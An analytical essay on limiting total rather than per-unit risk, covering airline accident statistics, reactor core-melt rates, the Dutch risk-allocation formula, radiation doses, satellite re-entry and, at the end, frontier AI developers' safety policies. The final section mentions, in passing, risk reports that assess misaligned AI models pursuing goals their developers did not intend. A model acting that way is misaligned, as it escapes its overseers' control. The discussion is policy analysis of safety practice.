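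| 2010–15 | 28.5 | 3.8 | 0.13 | 234 |
| 2025 | 35.2 | 4 | 0.11 | 308 |

The figures up to 2015 come from Flightglobal's *Airline Safety & Losses* (2016), which covers Western-built jets and excludes bombings and other deliberate acts. The flight totals for those years are Flightglobal's accident counts multiplied by its flights per accident. The 2025 figures come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and cover a similar set of aircraft. They include a cargo jet accident that killed two people in a ground vehicle but nobody on board.

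From the 1970s to the 1990s, the number of flights almost doubled, but the fatal accident rate per flight fell by 55%, so there were 13% fewer fatal accidents a year. From the 1990s to 2010–15, flights grew by 83%, but the rate fell by 80%, so there were 64% fewer fatal accidents a year. Traffic grew by a similar factor in both periods, so a simple learning curve can't explain why the rate fell so much more in the second.

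The earlier period looks worse when turboprops are included. Flightglobal's count rose from 33.1 fatal accidents a year in the 1980s to 37.9 in the 1990s, then fell to 18.2 in 2010–15.

### One major accident a week

In December 1997, the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, which the US Congress had created, warned that accidents would become more frequent as air traffic grew if the accident rate stopped falling (safety report reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation, *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium*, 1998). For 30 years, airlines worldwide had lost between one and three large jets per million departures. The commission expected flights to grow from 16.3 million in 1997 to more than 25 million by 2010. At an unchanged rate, there would then be a large-jet accident somewhere in the world every seven to ten days, and the yearly number in the United States would rise from three or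 four to six or seven.

The commission described the rate as relatively constant, which slightly understated the improvement. Total losses in Flightglobal's figures fell from about 2.2 per million flights in the 1970s to 1.3 in the 1990s. But the commission was right to worry about the total, because the number of jets lost in operation rose from 17.6 a year to 20.9 over the same period.

The commission also doubted that the industry could repeat its best improvement, which came in the 1960s when reliable jet engines replaced piston engines and the accident rate plunged. It saw no new technology that would have the same effect. It wanted airlines and regulators to collect data on the events that come before accidents, and it endorsed the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

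This goal was for the rate, whereas EUROCONTROL's was for the yearly count. With the traffic growth that the review commission forecast, an 80% cut in the rate would have reduced the count by 69%. The count would have returned to its old level only if traffic had grown fivefold.

Traffic passed 25 million flights, but accidents did not become weekly. Total losses of jets averaged 11.8 a year in 2010–15, about one a month. The worldwide fatal accident rate in those years was 80% below its 1990s average. That reduction is as large as the American goal, but it took longer than ten years, since the average rate for the 2000s was only 50% below that of the 1990s.

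The closest comparison for the United States is the North America, Central America and Caribbean region in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The fatal accident rate for the region's airlines fell from 0.30 per million departures in 1996–2005 to 0.17 in 2006–2015 and 0.09 in 2016–2025, a 70% drop in 20 years. However, the 1996–2005 figure already includes some years of improvement after 1997.

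### Is the rate still falling fast enough?

Boeing reports that from the previous decade to the most recent one, departures rose by 22% and the fatal accident rate fell by 60%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. Ma (2025), writing in Fortune, cites a study in which one measure of air safety improved by a factor of two nearly every decade. An accident rate that halves every ten years offsets any traffic growth below 7.2% a year.

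More recent figures show a smaller gap between the fall in the accident rate and the growth in flights. IATA (2026) gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, a fall of about 5% a year. Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year in the long run. If flights grow at the same rate, fatal accidents would decline by less than 2% a year. Even that decline is uncertain, because the later rate is based on only about 30 accidents, so chance could easily change it by a third.

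Much of the remaining improvement should come from replacing older aircraft. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The fourth, with electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits, made 59% of flights in 2025 and had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years. The third made the other 41% and had a rate of 0.14. These rates imply 2.9 fatal accidents a year. If fourth-generation jets had made every flight, the figure would be 1.4, but 20 years of 3.6% annual growth in flights would return it to 2.9. Replacing every older jet in that time would therefore only keep the yearly number of fatal accidents where it is, unless the newest generation also becomes safer.

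The comparison may make the newer jets look safer than they are. Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights, and its rates leave out the June 2025 Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing 787.

Even for a single year, the answer depends on what one counts. In ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, 2025 looks like a great improvement on 2024. In IATA's figures, fatal accidents rose slightly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) uses the widest definition of the three and includes small and old airliners:

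| Organisation | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 10 | 4 | 296 | 387 |
| IATA (on board only) | 7 | 8 | 244 | 394 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 15 | 12 | 271 | 453 |

All three show a sharp rise in deaths. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the Air India crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths in ICAO's figures. The year's results would therefore have been poor against a budget for deaths, but very good against a budget for fatal accidents as ICAO defines them.

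Boeing also excludes the Air India crash for now because its cause is undetermined. Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board for 2016–2025, and including the 241 people who died on the Air India aircraft would raise that total by 22%.

### How often do reactor cores melt?

Reactors worldwide had three to five core damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years by 2012, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). The lower count treats Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each, and the higher one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. That is a rate of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, four to ten times Rasmussen's estimate.

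Other estimates count different events:

| Work | What counts as an accident | Change over time | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochbaum (2015), in *New, Renewed, and Subsequent Nuclear Reactor Risks* | A meltdown at a US power reactor: one in about 3,100 reactor-years | None, the rate is constant | 1 in 3,100 |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* | Core damage anywhere in the world | None in this count | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
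| *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette | An event that costs more than $20 million | The rate falls until after Chernobyl, then levels off | About 1 in 500 to 1 in 330 |

Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry. He applies his rate to a hundred reactors and finds a 72.5% chance of at least one accident over 40 years and a 92.5% chance over 80 years, which is how long reactors might run if the NRC renews their licences twice. At the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the chance over 80 years is 55%. These figures assume that the reactors never get safer, and his higher rate is based on a single accident in 1979.

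The global record is not much firmer. Take three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were high enough to make 8.77 accidents the expected number, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were so low that the expected number was 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval for the rate therefore runs from

0.62 / 15,000 ≈ 1 in 24,000 to 8.77 / 15,000 ≈ 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year

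With 400 reactors, the two ends of that interval correspond to one core melt every 60 years and one every four years. Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 is just inside the interval, and so is the NRC's benchmark. Using five events instead of three would make the interval look narrower, but it would count the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent accidents when one tsunami caused them all.

The same method applied to Lochbaum's single American meltdown gives a range from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 560. The interval for jets is much narrower. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025, which gives an interval of 21 to 44, so a large improvement could be detected within a decade or two.

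A trend in the accident rate is even harder to estimate than the rate itself. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened in the first half of the 15,000 reactor-years and Fukushima in the second. Based on those counts, reactors in the second half could have been anywhere from about 120 times safer to ten times more dangerous than in the first.

The absence of core melts since Fukushima is also weak evidence that reactors have become safer. The world's roughly 400 reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since then. If the true rate were still one melt per 5,000 reactor-years, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none in that time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 20,000, the industry would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, which would take 400 reactors 150 years.

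### Can small accidents stand in for large ones?

Researchers who want more data can include less serious events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compares the costs of 99 events from 1952 to 2009 with engineers' risk calculations, which predict that very costly accidents are extremely rare. The recorded frequency of events falls much more slowly as cost rises than the calculations predict, and accidents costing over $1 billion are about a hundred times more frequent than predicted. The events come from several kinds of nuclear facility, so they do not describe power reactors alone.

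*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* models how often events happen and how much damage they do, and lets both change over time. It addresses the objection that old statistics soon become useless when an industry learns from its accidents. It replies that insurers have found stable patterns in losses even though the people and firms they insure also learn. This reply is fair for events that happen about once a year but less convincing for core melts, because there are only three to work from and insurers rarely have so few claims.

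The rate of costly events fell, so the industry probably learned something. But the study also finds that the largest accidents, which it calls "dragon kings", don't follow the pattern of the smaller ones. In these accidents, damage can cause more damage, as when the explosion at one Fukushima reactor wrecked equipment meant to save another. If the worst accidents have different causes from the small ones, an operator can reduce small failures without making a disaster less likely.

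### Why flying became safer

Airliners crashed often enough for people to learn from the crashes. Counting turboprops, Flightglobal records about 400 fatal accidents in the 1970s, which killed nearly 15,000 passengers and crew. Many had similar causes, so investigators could see patterns and engineers could check whether a remedy worked. For example, crews kept flying jets into the ground while still in control of them. Airbus reports that third-generation jets, which introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings, had an 87% lower rate of such accidents than second-generation jets. The new equipment may not explain the whole drop, because older jets also flew in more dangerous decades, but it is clear how the equipment helps crews avoid these accidents.

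An industry whose accidents are rare catastrophes can't learn this way. It would have to suffer dozens of them before a pattern emerged, and society would probably close it down first. It can still learn a good deal from one accident, but mainly about that kind of accident. After Fukushima, the NRC required nuclear plants to have equipment that could cool every reactor on a site at once.

Operators can also learn from near misses, which do less harm than accidents. The 1997 commission wanted airlines to analyse recorded flight data and let staff report mistakes without punishment. Nuclear operators can likewise learn from failed pumps and unplanned shutdowns, though the "dragon king" finding is a reason to doubt that those lessons apply to the worst accidents.

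Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation partly blames a failure to act on warning signals in time. In an article in ISHN, a magazine on industrial safety, the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board describes an aeroplane that overran a runway, killing four people. Engineers had analysed its systems for certification in 1993 and again in 2001 after an accident, but the design problem behind both accidents remained until the second crash.

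Publishing accident investigations lets other airlines learn from them. Countries have agreed through ICAO to investigate accidents and publish the findings, but many do not. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for only about 41% of fatal airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024. IATA puts the completion rate for accident reports at 63% for all accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa has the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate. However, the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, has the highest completion rate, 81%, and its accidents are nearly twice as frequent as the world average. These regional comparisons are a weak test of whether investigations improve safety, because a good report from one country can protect passengers everywhere. This kind of sharing is also possible for rare catastrophes, and it matters more when there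 are few accidents to learn from.

Designs also changed slowly. Airbus dates its four generations of jets to 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988, and the newest is still in production. A fault found in one aircraft is therefore likely to exist in hundreds of others, and a correction stays useful for decades. Reactor designs last too, but there are far fewer copies of each, so experience with each one accumulates slowly. Long service also delays the replacement of old designs with safer ones. This delay is much longer for reactors, which might run for 80 years, than for airliners, which the FAA assumes retire at 35.

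New safety rules become harder to justify as safety improves. Claims Journal's *Fatal Air Crash Decline Presents Safety Challenge* (2012) quotes an official on how hard it is to show that new rules are worth their cost when crashes are so rare. A rule that prevented a tenth of all deaths on jets would have saved about 76 lives a year in the 1970s but only 23 a year in 2010–15. It would probably also have cost more in the later period, because it would have covered more aircraft and pilots. The FAA began revising its pilot training rules in 1999 and had still not finished in February 2009, when a captain reacted wrongly as his airliner began to stall near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Congress then ordered new rules, and the FAA missed the deadline.

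## How can a total be divided among many sources?

When the number of units grows faster than each unit's risk falls, a regulator who wants to keep total risk from rising has to limit how much each source may contribute. Dutch engineers developed a formula that derives the limit for a single plant from a limit on deaths in the whole country. Radiation protection has used a cruder method for decades. Regulators limit the risk from each satellite that falls back to Earth, but they have no limit for all satellites combined.

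### From a national limit to a limit for one plant

The formula began with flood defences. Vrijling (1985), in *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands*, written for a Dutch advisory committee on dykes, approached acceptable failure probabilities in two ways, through economics and through accident statistics. The statistical approach led to a limit on deaths nationwide, which TU Delft gives as

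E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

E is the expected number of deaths a year from one kind of activity, such as running chemical plants. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the yearly toll varies around that average. The factor k sets how much this variation counts, and its proposed value is 3. The policy factor, β, is larger for risks that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory.

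Including the standard deviation makes the limit stricter for systems that could kill many people at once. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person with one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. (The textbook misprints the first standard deviation as 0.0099.) With k = 3, the left side of the formula is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second, so the second system uses up about ten times as much of the national limit.

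To divide a national total among plants, suppose a country has N plants that fail independently, and each has a chance p per year of an accident that kills x people. Here N is the number of plants, not the number of deaths as in an FN curve.

1. The expected number of deaths is E = N × p × x.
2. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is p × (1 − p) × x² for one plant, or very nearly p × x² if accidents are rare.
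3. Variances of independent plants add up, so σ = x × √(N × p) for the country.
4. For rare, large accidents, σ is much larger than E, so E can be dropped. The limit becomes k × x × √(N × p) ≤ 100 × β.
5. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ C/x², where C = [100β/(k√N)]².

This limit line has the same form as the Dutch one, with α = 2. TU Delft attributes it to a 1998 paper by Vrijling and colleagues and notes that β = 0.03, k = 3 and N = 1,000 reproduce the Dutch line for hazardous plants. With these values, 100β is 3 and k√N is 94.9, so the ratio is 0.0316 and its square is 0.001.

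Dropping E in the fourth step introduces little error. If 1,000 plants are exactly on the line, the standard deviation is 1 and the expected number of deaths is 1/x. For accidents that kill ten people (x = 10), the left side of the national formula is then 3.1, slightly above the limit of 3.

Because N appears under a square root that is then squared, C is inversely proportional to the number of plants. Doubling the plants halves the frequency each is allowed:

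| Number of plants | C | Accident with 10 deaths, permitted for each plant | The same accident, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | Once in 200,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | Once in 400,000 years | Once in 100 years |

This is a total risk budget with equal shares, whereas the fixed Dutch line let the national total grow with the number of plants.

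### How much the match with the Dutch line proves

The formula's agreement with the official Dutch line depends on the choice of β, so it does not by itself confirm the formula. The value used, 0.03, lies between TU Delft's figures for a factory and for flooding. Because C rises with the square of β, a value of 0.01 would make the formula's line nine times stricter than the official one, and 0.1 would make it eleven times looser.

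The line's history also suggests that the formula had little to do with how officials used the line. According to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, the Dutch government first developed the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). It later applied the same line to every site under the European major-accident rules. If the number of plants had mattered, officials would probably have tightened the line when they extended it to more sites, but C stayed at 0.001. The formula does show what national limit the line would imply for 1,000 plants.

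*The use of individual and societal risk criteria* describes the line as a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they gave proper reasons, so it was not a legal limit. Authorities also had to justify increases in societal risk that stayed below the line.

The derivation makes two assumptions that favour the plants. The first is that every accident kills the same number of people. A real plant can have small accidents as well as large ones, and its FN curve may touch the line at many points. If the FN curves of all 1,000 plants followed the line from one death to 1,000 deaths, the left side of the national formula would be about 12.6, four times the limit.

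The calculation also assumes that plants fail independently. If all 1,000 failed together, each plant's permitted frequency would have to be a thousand times lower, with C at 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³. C would then fall with the square of the number of plants, so doubling the number would cut each plant's allowance to a quarter.

The method uses accident statistics to determine what is acceptable. This assumes that society has found a reasonable balance between safety and other interests by trial and error, so that the risks people live with reveal the risks they accept. Jongejan calls this controversial, though useful for spotting unusually dangerous activities. He also doubts that β should depend on whether people choose a risk. A poor man who drives an old, unsafe car to work has little choice, but he accepts the risk because he has no other way to get there. Jongejan would base β on what people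 would have to give up to do without the activity or to make it safer.

### Larger shares for larger sources

Equal shares would give a filling station and a refinery the same limit, although the refinery produces far more. Jongejan thinks a national risk budget should ideally go where reducing risk is most expensive, so that reductions are made where they are cheaper. Since nobody knows these costs for every plant, he suggests dividing the budget according to the amount of hazardous material at each one, measuring each substance in multiples of its threshold in the European rules.

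He works through an invented network of six roads. The most-used road carries 250,000 tonnes of LPG and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year. The thresholds are 200 tonnes for LPG and 25 tonnes for chlorine. Dividing each amount by its threshold gives 1,250 + 200 = 1,450 units, or 36% of the total for all six roads. The national line for road transport is 1.5/x² a year, so this road gets 0.54/x², while the least-used road gets about 0.06/x².

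If a seventh road opened with 1,000 units of its own, the first road's share would fall to 29% and its limit to 0.43/x², even though the people who use and maintain that road had done nothing differently. If the new road only took traffic from the others, their limits would fall in line with what they carried, and the change would be easier to accept.

Jongejan's national line just touches the estimated risk of Dutch road transport at the time. His budget is therefore based on existing practice, as EUROCONTROL's was, and does not establish whether that total was a good one.

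The choice between equal shares and shares by size can matter more than anything else in the calculation. With β = 0.1 and k = 3, the national constant for flooding is 11.1. Dividing this equally among about 100 dike rings gives each a limit of 0.11, as in TU Delft's example. Dividing it by population would give South Holland a limit of 4, 36 times as much, because it has about 3.6 million of the roughly 10 million people in flood-prone areas. Jonkman and colleagues estimate South Holland's actual value at 103, which is 26 times the population-based limit and more than 900 times the equal-share limit.

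Neither answer settles how high South Holland's dikes should be. Giving a populous area a larger share of the total risk makes sense if population stands for the benefits of living there. But a cost-benefit calculation favors higher dikes in a populous area, because the same dike protects more people and property. The Delft engineers deal with such conflicts by applying whichever of three criteria is strictest: the limit on individual risk, the limit on societal risk or the economic optimum.

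Measuring size by the amount of hazardous material also gives a plant a larger allowance if it doubles its stock and a smaller one if it replaces chlorine with something safer. Dividing the budget in proportion to useful output, such as electricity or passengers carried, avoids this problem, but regulators then have to compare the usefulness of different products.

### Radiation doses and the room left for others

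Radiation protection limits each person's total dose, so it doesn't need to count the sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, sets a limit of 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public. The limit covers all regulated sources together, but excludes natural background radiation and medical treatment. A dose of that size adds roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

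Each source also has a dose constraint, which is set below the overall limit. In Britain, the constraint for a new source is 0.3 millisieverts a year, and the combined dose from all discharges at one site must stay within 0.5. Someone who lives near three new sources, each exactly at its constraint, receives at most 0.9 millisieverts a year from them, which is below the limit, but a fourth could raise her dose to 1.2, which is above it.

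The method works because doses usually fall with distance, so hardly anyone gets a large dose from four sites at once. A regulator can license a new source without reopening the permits of the others, which is a big practical advantage over the Delft formula. If many sources are close together, or if their discharges spread around the world, the margin under the total limit runs out and someone has to add up the doses.

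Like any limit on individual risk, this arrangement lets the expected number of deaths rise with the number of plants. In the 1970s, Nordic radiation authorities therefore added a limit on the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses. Sweden's 1977 rules limited it to 5 person-sieverts per gigawatt of installed power per year of operation.

The limit included doses that people would receive in later years, because some radioactive substances stay in the environment for a very long time. By limiting the total dose that each year's discharges will eventually cause, a regulator also limits the highest yearly dose in the future. Suppose a year's discharges cause a collective dose of 1 person-sievert in each of the next five years, 5 in all. If the plant discharges the same amount every year, then after five years people are receiving doses from five years' discharges, and the yearly total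 levels off at 5 person-sieverts.

The Swedish number is a rate per gigawatt, so the total grows with the industry. Turning it into a ceiling requires an upper bound on how much nuclear power people will ever want. If that bound is 10 kilowatts per person, more electricity than any country uses per person today, 5 person-sieverts per gigawatt comes to an average of 0.05 millisieverts per person a year. A generous upper bound on demand stays valid much longer than EUROCONTROL's traffic forecast for a single year. But the ceiling holds only if demand stays below the bound, and for a technology with no obvious limit to demand, it may be impossible to find one.

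Under a limit per gigawatt, a company also gains no advantage by building ten small reactors instead of one large one. In the earlier example of an American expansion, a core damage limit per gigawatt would have removed the tenfold difference in accidents between small new reactors and large ones.

### Schiphol's cap

Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, shows why it matters what the total measures. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) includes "stand still" and "summed weighted risk" among the stages of policy there. A stand-still rule requires that risk around the airport not rise above its earlier level. Summed weighted risk adds up the individual risk at nearby homes, so it depends on where aircraft fly and where people live.

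*Ontwikkeling van het groepsrisico rond Schiphol, 1990-2010* (2005), a report by RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, estimated that the chance of a crash around Schiphol with many casualties on the ground had about doubled since 1990. The institute expected little further growth until 2010 because it foresaw no great increase in traffic and thought planners could control building in risky places.

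A government decree that took effect in 2003 capped a different quantity, the airport's total risk weight. It is the number of flights multiplied by the probability of a crash per flight and the weight of the aircraft, added up over all types. The cap was about 9.7 tonnes a year. Suppose the average aircraft weighs 100 tonnes and crashes once in 5 million flights. Then 400,000 flights have a total risk weight of

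400,000 × (1 / 5,000,000) × 100 = 8 tonnes

At the cap, the airport could handle about 486,000 such flights. If airlines switched to aircraft that crash half as often, the airport could handle twice as many. The rule therefore let traffic grow only as fast as safety improved, as a total risk budget should. It also gave the airport a reason to prefer safer and lighter aircraft.

But total risk weight leaves out the people on the ground, so a new housing estate under a flight path raises the expected number of deaths without changing the total. This suits the airport, which controls its flights but not its neighbours' town plans. Somebody else therefore has to limit building, as RIVM assumed would happen. Noise limits and, later, an agreed ceiling of 500,000 flights a year restricted Schiphol's growth more tightly than the safety cap did.

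### Satellites that fall back to Earth

Companies that run large satellite networks dispose of old satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere, but some parts may survive and reach the ground. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, required in its 2020 rules that the risk of a casualty be below 1 in 10,000 for an individual spacecraft. The European Space Agency applies the same figure to re-entries from its own missions.

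A per-satellite limit made sense when re-entries were occasional. A network of 10,000 satellites that each last five years has 2,000 re-entries a year. If every satellite is exactly at the limit, the network can be expected to injure or kill one person every five years. With 40,000 satellites, that rises to four people every five years, even though each satellite still meets the limit.

In 2023 the FAA projected for Congress that if the planned networks were built and debris from them survived re-entry, about 28,000 hazardous fragments a year would reach the ground by 2035. They would injure or kill a total of 0.6 people a year on average, or about one every two years. Six thousand re-entries a year would produce the same average if each were exactly at the limit. The FAA put the yearly chance of debris bringing down an aircraft at 7 in 10,000.

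Most of the projected risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, and SpaceX demanded a correction. It objected that the analysis relied on an old NASA study of a different company's satellites, whereas Starlink satellites are designed to burn up completely. SpaceX wrote that about 325 of them had already re-entered and nobody had found any debris.

If the objection to the risk per satellite is correct, most of the total risk disappears too, because the total is that risk multiplied by the number of satellites. But the 325 re-entries were weak evidence for the objection. Even at the limit of 1 in 10,000 each, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.03, and most fragments would fall into the sea or onto land where nobody would look. In 2024 a piece of a Starlink satellite weighing about 2.5 kilograms was found on a farm in Saskatchewan, and SpaceX confirmed that it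 was theirs. One fragment doesn't prove the FAA's figure right, but the satellites evidently don't always burn up completely.

Under the US government's standard practices for orbital debris, revised in 2019, agencies are to limit the cumulative casualty risk from re-entries of any network of 100 or more satellites, but the practices set no number for that limit. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a Space Act to replace differing national rules, including those on debris, with common ones.

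If the FCC applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to a whole network with 2,000 re-entries a year, each satellite's share would be 1 in 20 million. An operator could meet this only by making sure that almost nothing survived re-entry, or by steering satellites into empty ocean. The FCC would also have to stop companies from registering one network as several. A limit for each network would still be a per-unit target, so the total risk could rise as the number of networks grew.

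### What each rule does when a new source arrives

Any way of dividing a budget works tolerably well while the list of sources stays the same. The differences appear when someone new applies. Suppose four operators together use all of a budget of 100 points, where a point might stand for one expected death in 1,000 years. A fifth wants to open a plant with a risk of 20 points. If the budget stays at 100, three of the possible rules give these allowances:

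| Operator | Output | Risk today | Equal shares | Shares by output | Shares by past risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Newcomer | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Equal shares are simple, and ICAO splits its collision target equally among three dimensions. Here, equal shares leave room for the newcomer, but B has to halve its risk while D, the smallest operator, receives twice what it needs. B could also split into two companies and claim two shares.

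Dividing the total in proportion to output removes the gain from splitting and rewards A, which produces the most for the risk it imposes. But everyone's allowance shrinks whenever anyone expands, so an operator that designed a plant to last 40 years can't know what standard it will have to meet in year ten. Existing reactors posed the same difficulty under the NRC's Backfit Rule.

Shares based on past risk, usually called grandfathering, give existing operators that certainty and put the whole burden on the newcomer. They also reward operators with higher risk per unit of output. C keeps 30 points for 20 units of output, while A has only 20 points for twice the output. Operators who know that grandfathering is coming have a reason to put off safety improvements until after the regulator has recorded their risk.

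Allocating the budget first come, first served produces the same outcome once the budget is full, because nothing is left for newcomers. Until then it is more open to them, but like the Flemish "bucket of risk", it encourages a rush to apply and ignores what a project is worth.

A reserve avoids some of these problems. Suppose the regulator had set aside 20 points at the start and divided the other 80 by output. The four operators would have had 32, 24, 16 and 8 points from the first day, the same shares they end up with under the output rule after the newcomer arrives. They could have planned for those shares, and nobody's permit would have to change. Radiation constraints leave room for other sources in much the same way. The drawback is that existing operators have to be safer, or produce less, for the sake of an applicant who may never appear. The fifth operator would also use up the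 reserve, leaving nothing for a sixth.

Finally, the regulator can auction the points or let operators trade them. Suppose it costs $1 million to remove a point of risk at B's plant, $3 million at C's, $6 million at D's and $8 million at A's. Under the output rule without trading, B has to remove 16 points, C 14 and D 2, at a total cost of $70 million, while A leaves 12 points unused. If they can trade, B removes 20 points for $20 million, the newcomer opens and the total stays at 100. Even bringing the total down to 88, as the output rule does, would cost $32 million if B removed all 32 points.

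This comes close to what Jongejan wanted, since the reductions happen where they are cheapest and the regulator doesn't have to know the costs. Trading also separates who makes the improvement from who pays for it. B makes the same improvement whether operators start with their past shares or with shares based on output. With past shares, the newcomer has to buy 20 points from B. With shares based on output, the newcomer pays nothing, and C and D buy points from A and B.

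Governments have successfully used trading for sulphur dioxide, which power stations can measure in their chimneys. Nobody can measure a probability of disaster that directly, so an operator could create points to sell by hiring a more optimistic analyst. If risk estimates depended on the choice of model as much as the Dutch risk contours did, trades would mostly reflect differences in modelling assumptions.

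Points also aren't as interchangeable as tonnes of gas nearly are. If a plant in a remote area sells its points to one beside a town, the total may stay the same while the people in the town bear more of it, so a limit on individual risk has to apply alongside the market. Copies of a single design can also fail from a shared cause. In the Delft formula, ten points in such copies would have a larger standard deviation than ten points spread over different designs and use up more of the budget, so a fair market would have to charge more for them.

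Under any of these rules, the regulator can make room for newcomers by issuing allowances that expire. An operator with a 15-year allowance knows its standard for those 15 years, and the regulator can divide the budget again when the allowance runs out.

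## Do AI developers' safety policies limit total risk?

The safety policies of leading AI developers mostly set conditions for one model at a time. They don't cap the combined risk from all models, and few state how much risk even one model may carry. Some companies discuss total risk, but mainly to explain why they might relax their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

### What the policies limit

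A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

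AI developers' safety policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Models with that ability need filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft, among other safeguards. A second threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

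These thresholds describe what a model can do and don't give a probability that anyone will be harmed. Anthropic comes closest to a risk limit in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using the developer's products or stealing its models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

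OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. On an FN curve, the death threshold would be a value of N without a value of F. OpenAI estimates the probability of some of these harms and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", but its rules for accepting risk give no maximum probability. The definition also leaves out smaller incidents. A thousand incidents with ten deaths each would kill 10,000 people, but none would exceed the death threshold.

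If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This caution lowers the risk from each model, but the test does not become stricter as the number of models with a given ability grows.

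Google DeepMind also builds its framework around critical capability levels. In a September 2025 update, it said its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers' emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management. Their review relies mainly on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability threshold is at best a proxy for those two quantities. Thresholds can't be added together, so even a complete list of which models have crossed which thresholds would not give the total risk. The review mostly covers what individual organisations can do to manage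 risk.

### Anthropic's assessments of the whole company

Two parts of Anthropic's policy apply to more than one model at a time. One is the Risk Report, which the company now publishes regularly and which covers its models together, including some it has not released. The headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describe the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as "low". They call it "very unlikely" that the company has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment.

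Risks described in such words are hard to add up. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000. If a company faced ten independent dangers, each very unlikely, the first reader would put the chance of at least one occurring at 40% and the second at 1%.

The other part is a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, or expects them to, plausibly because of automated research. The threshold can be met without any one model being responsible.

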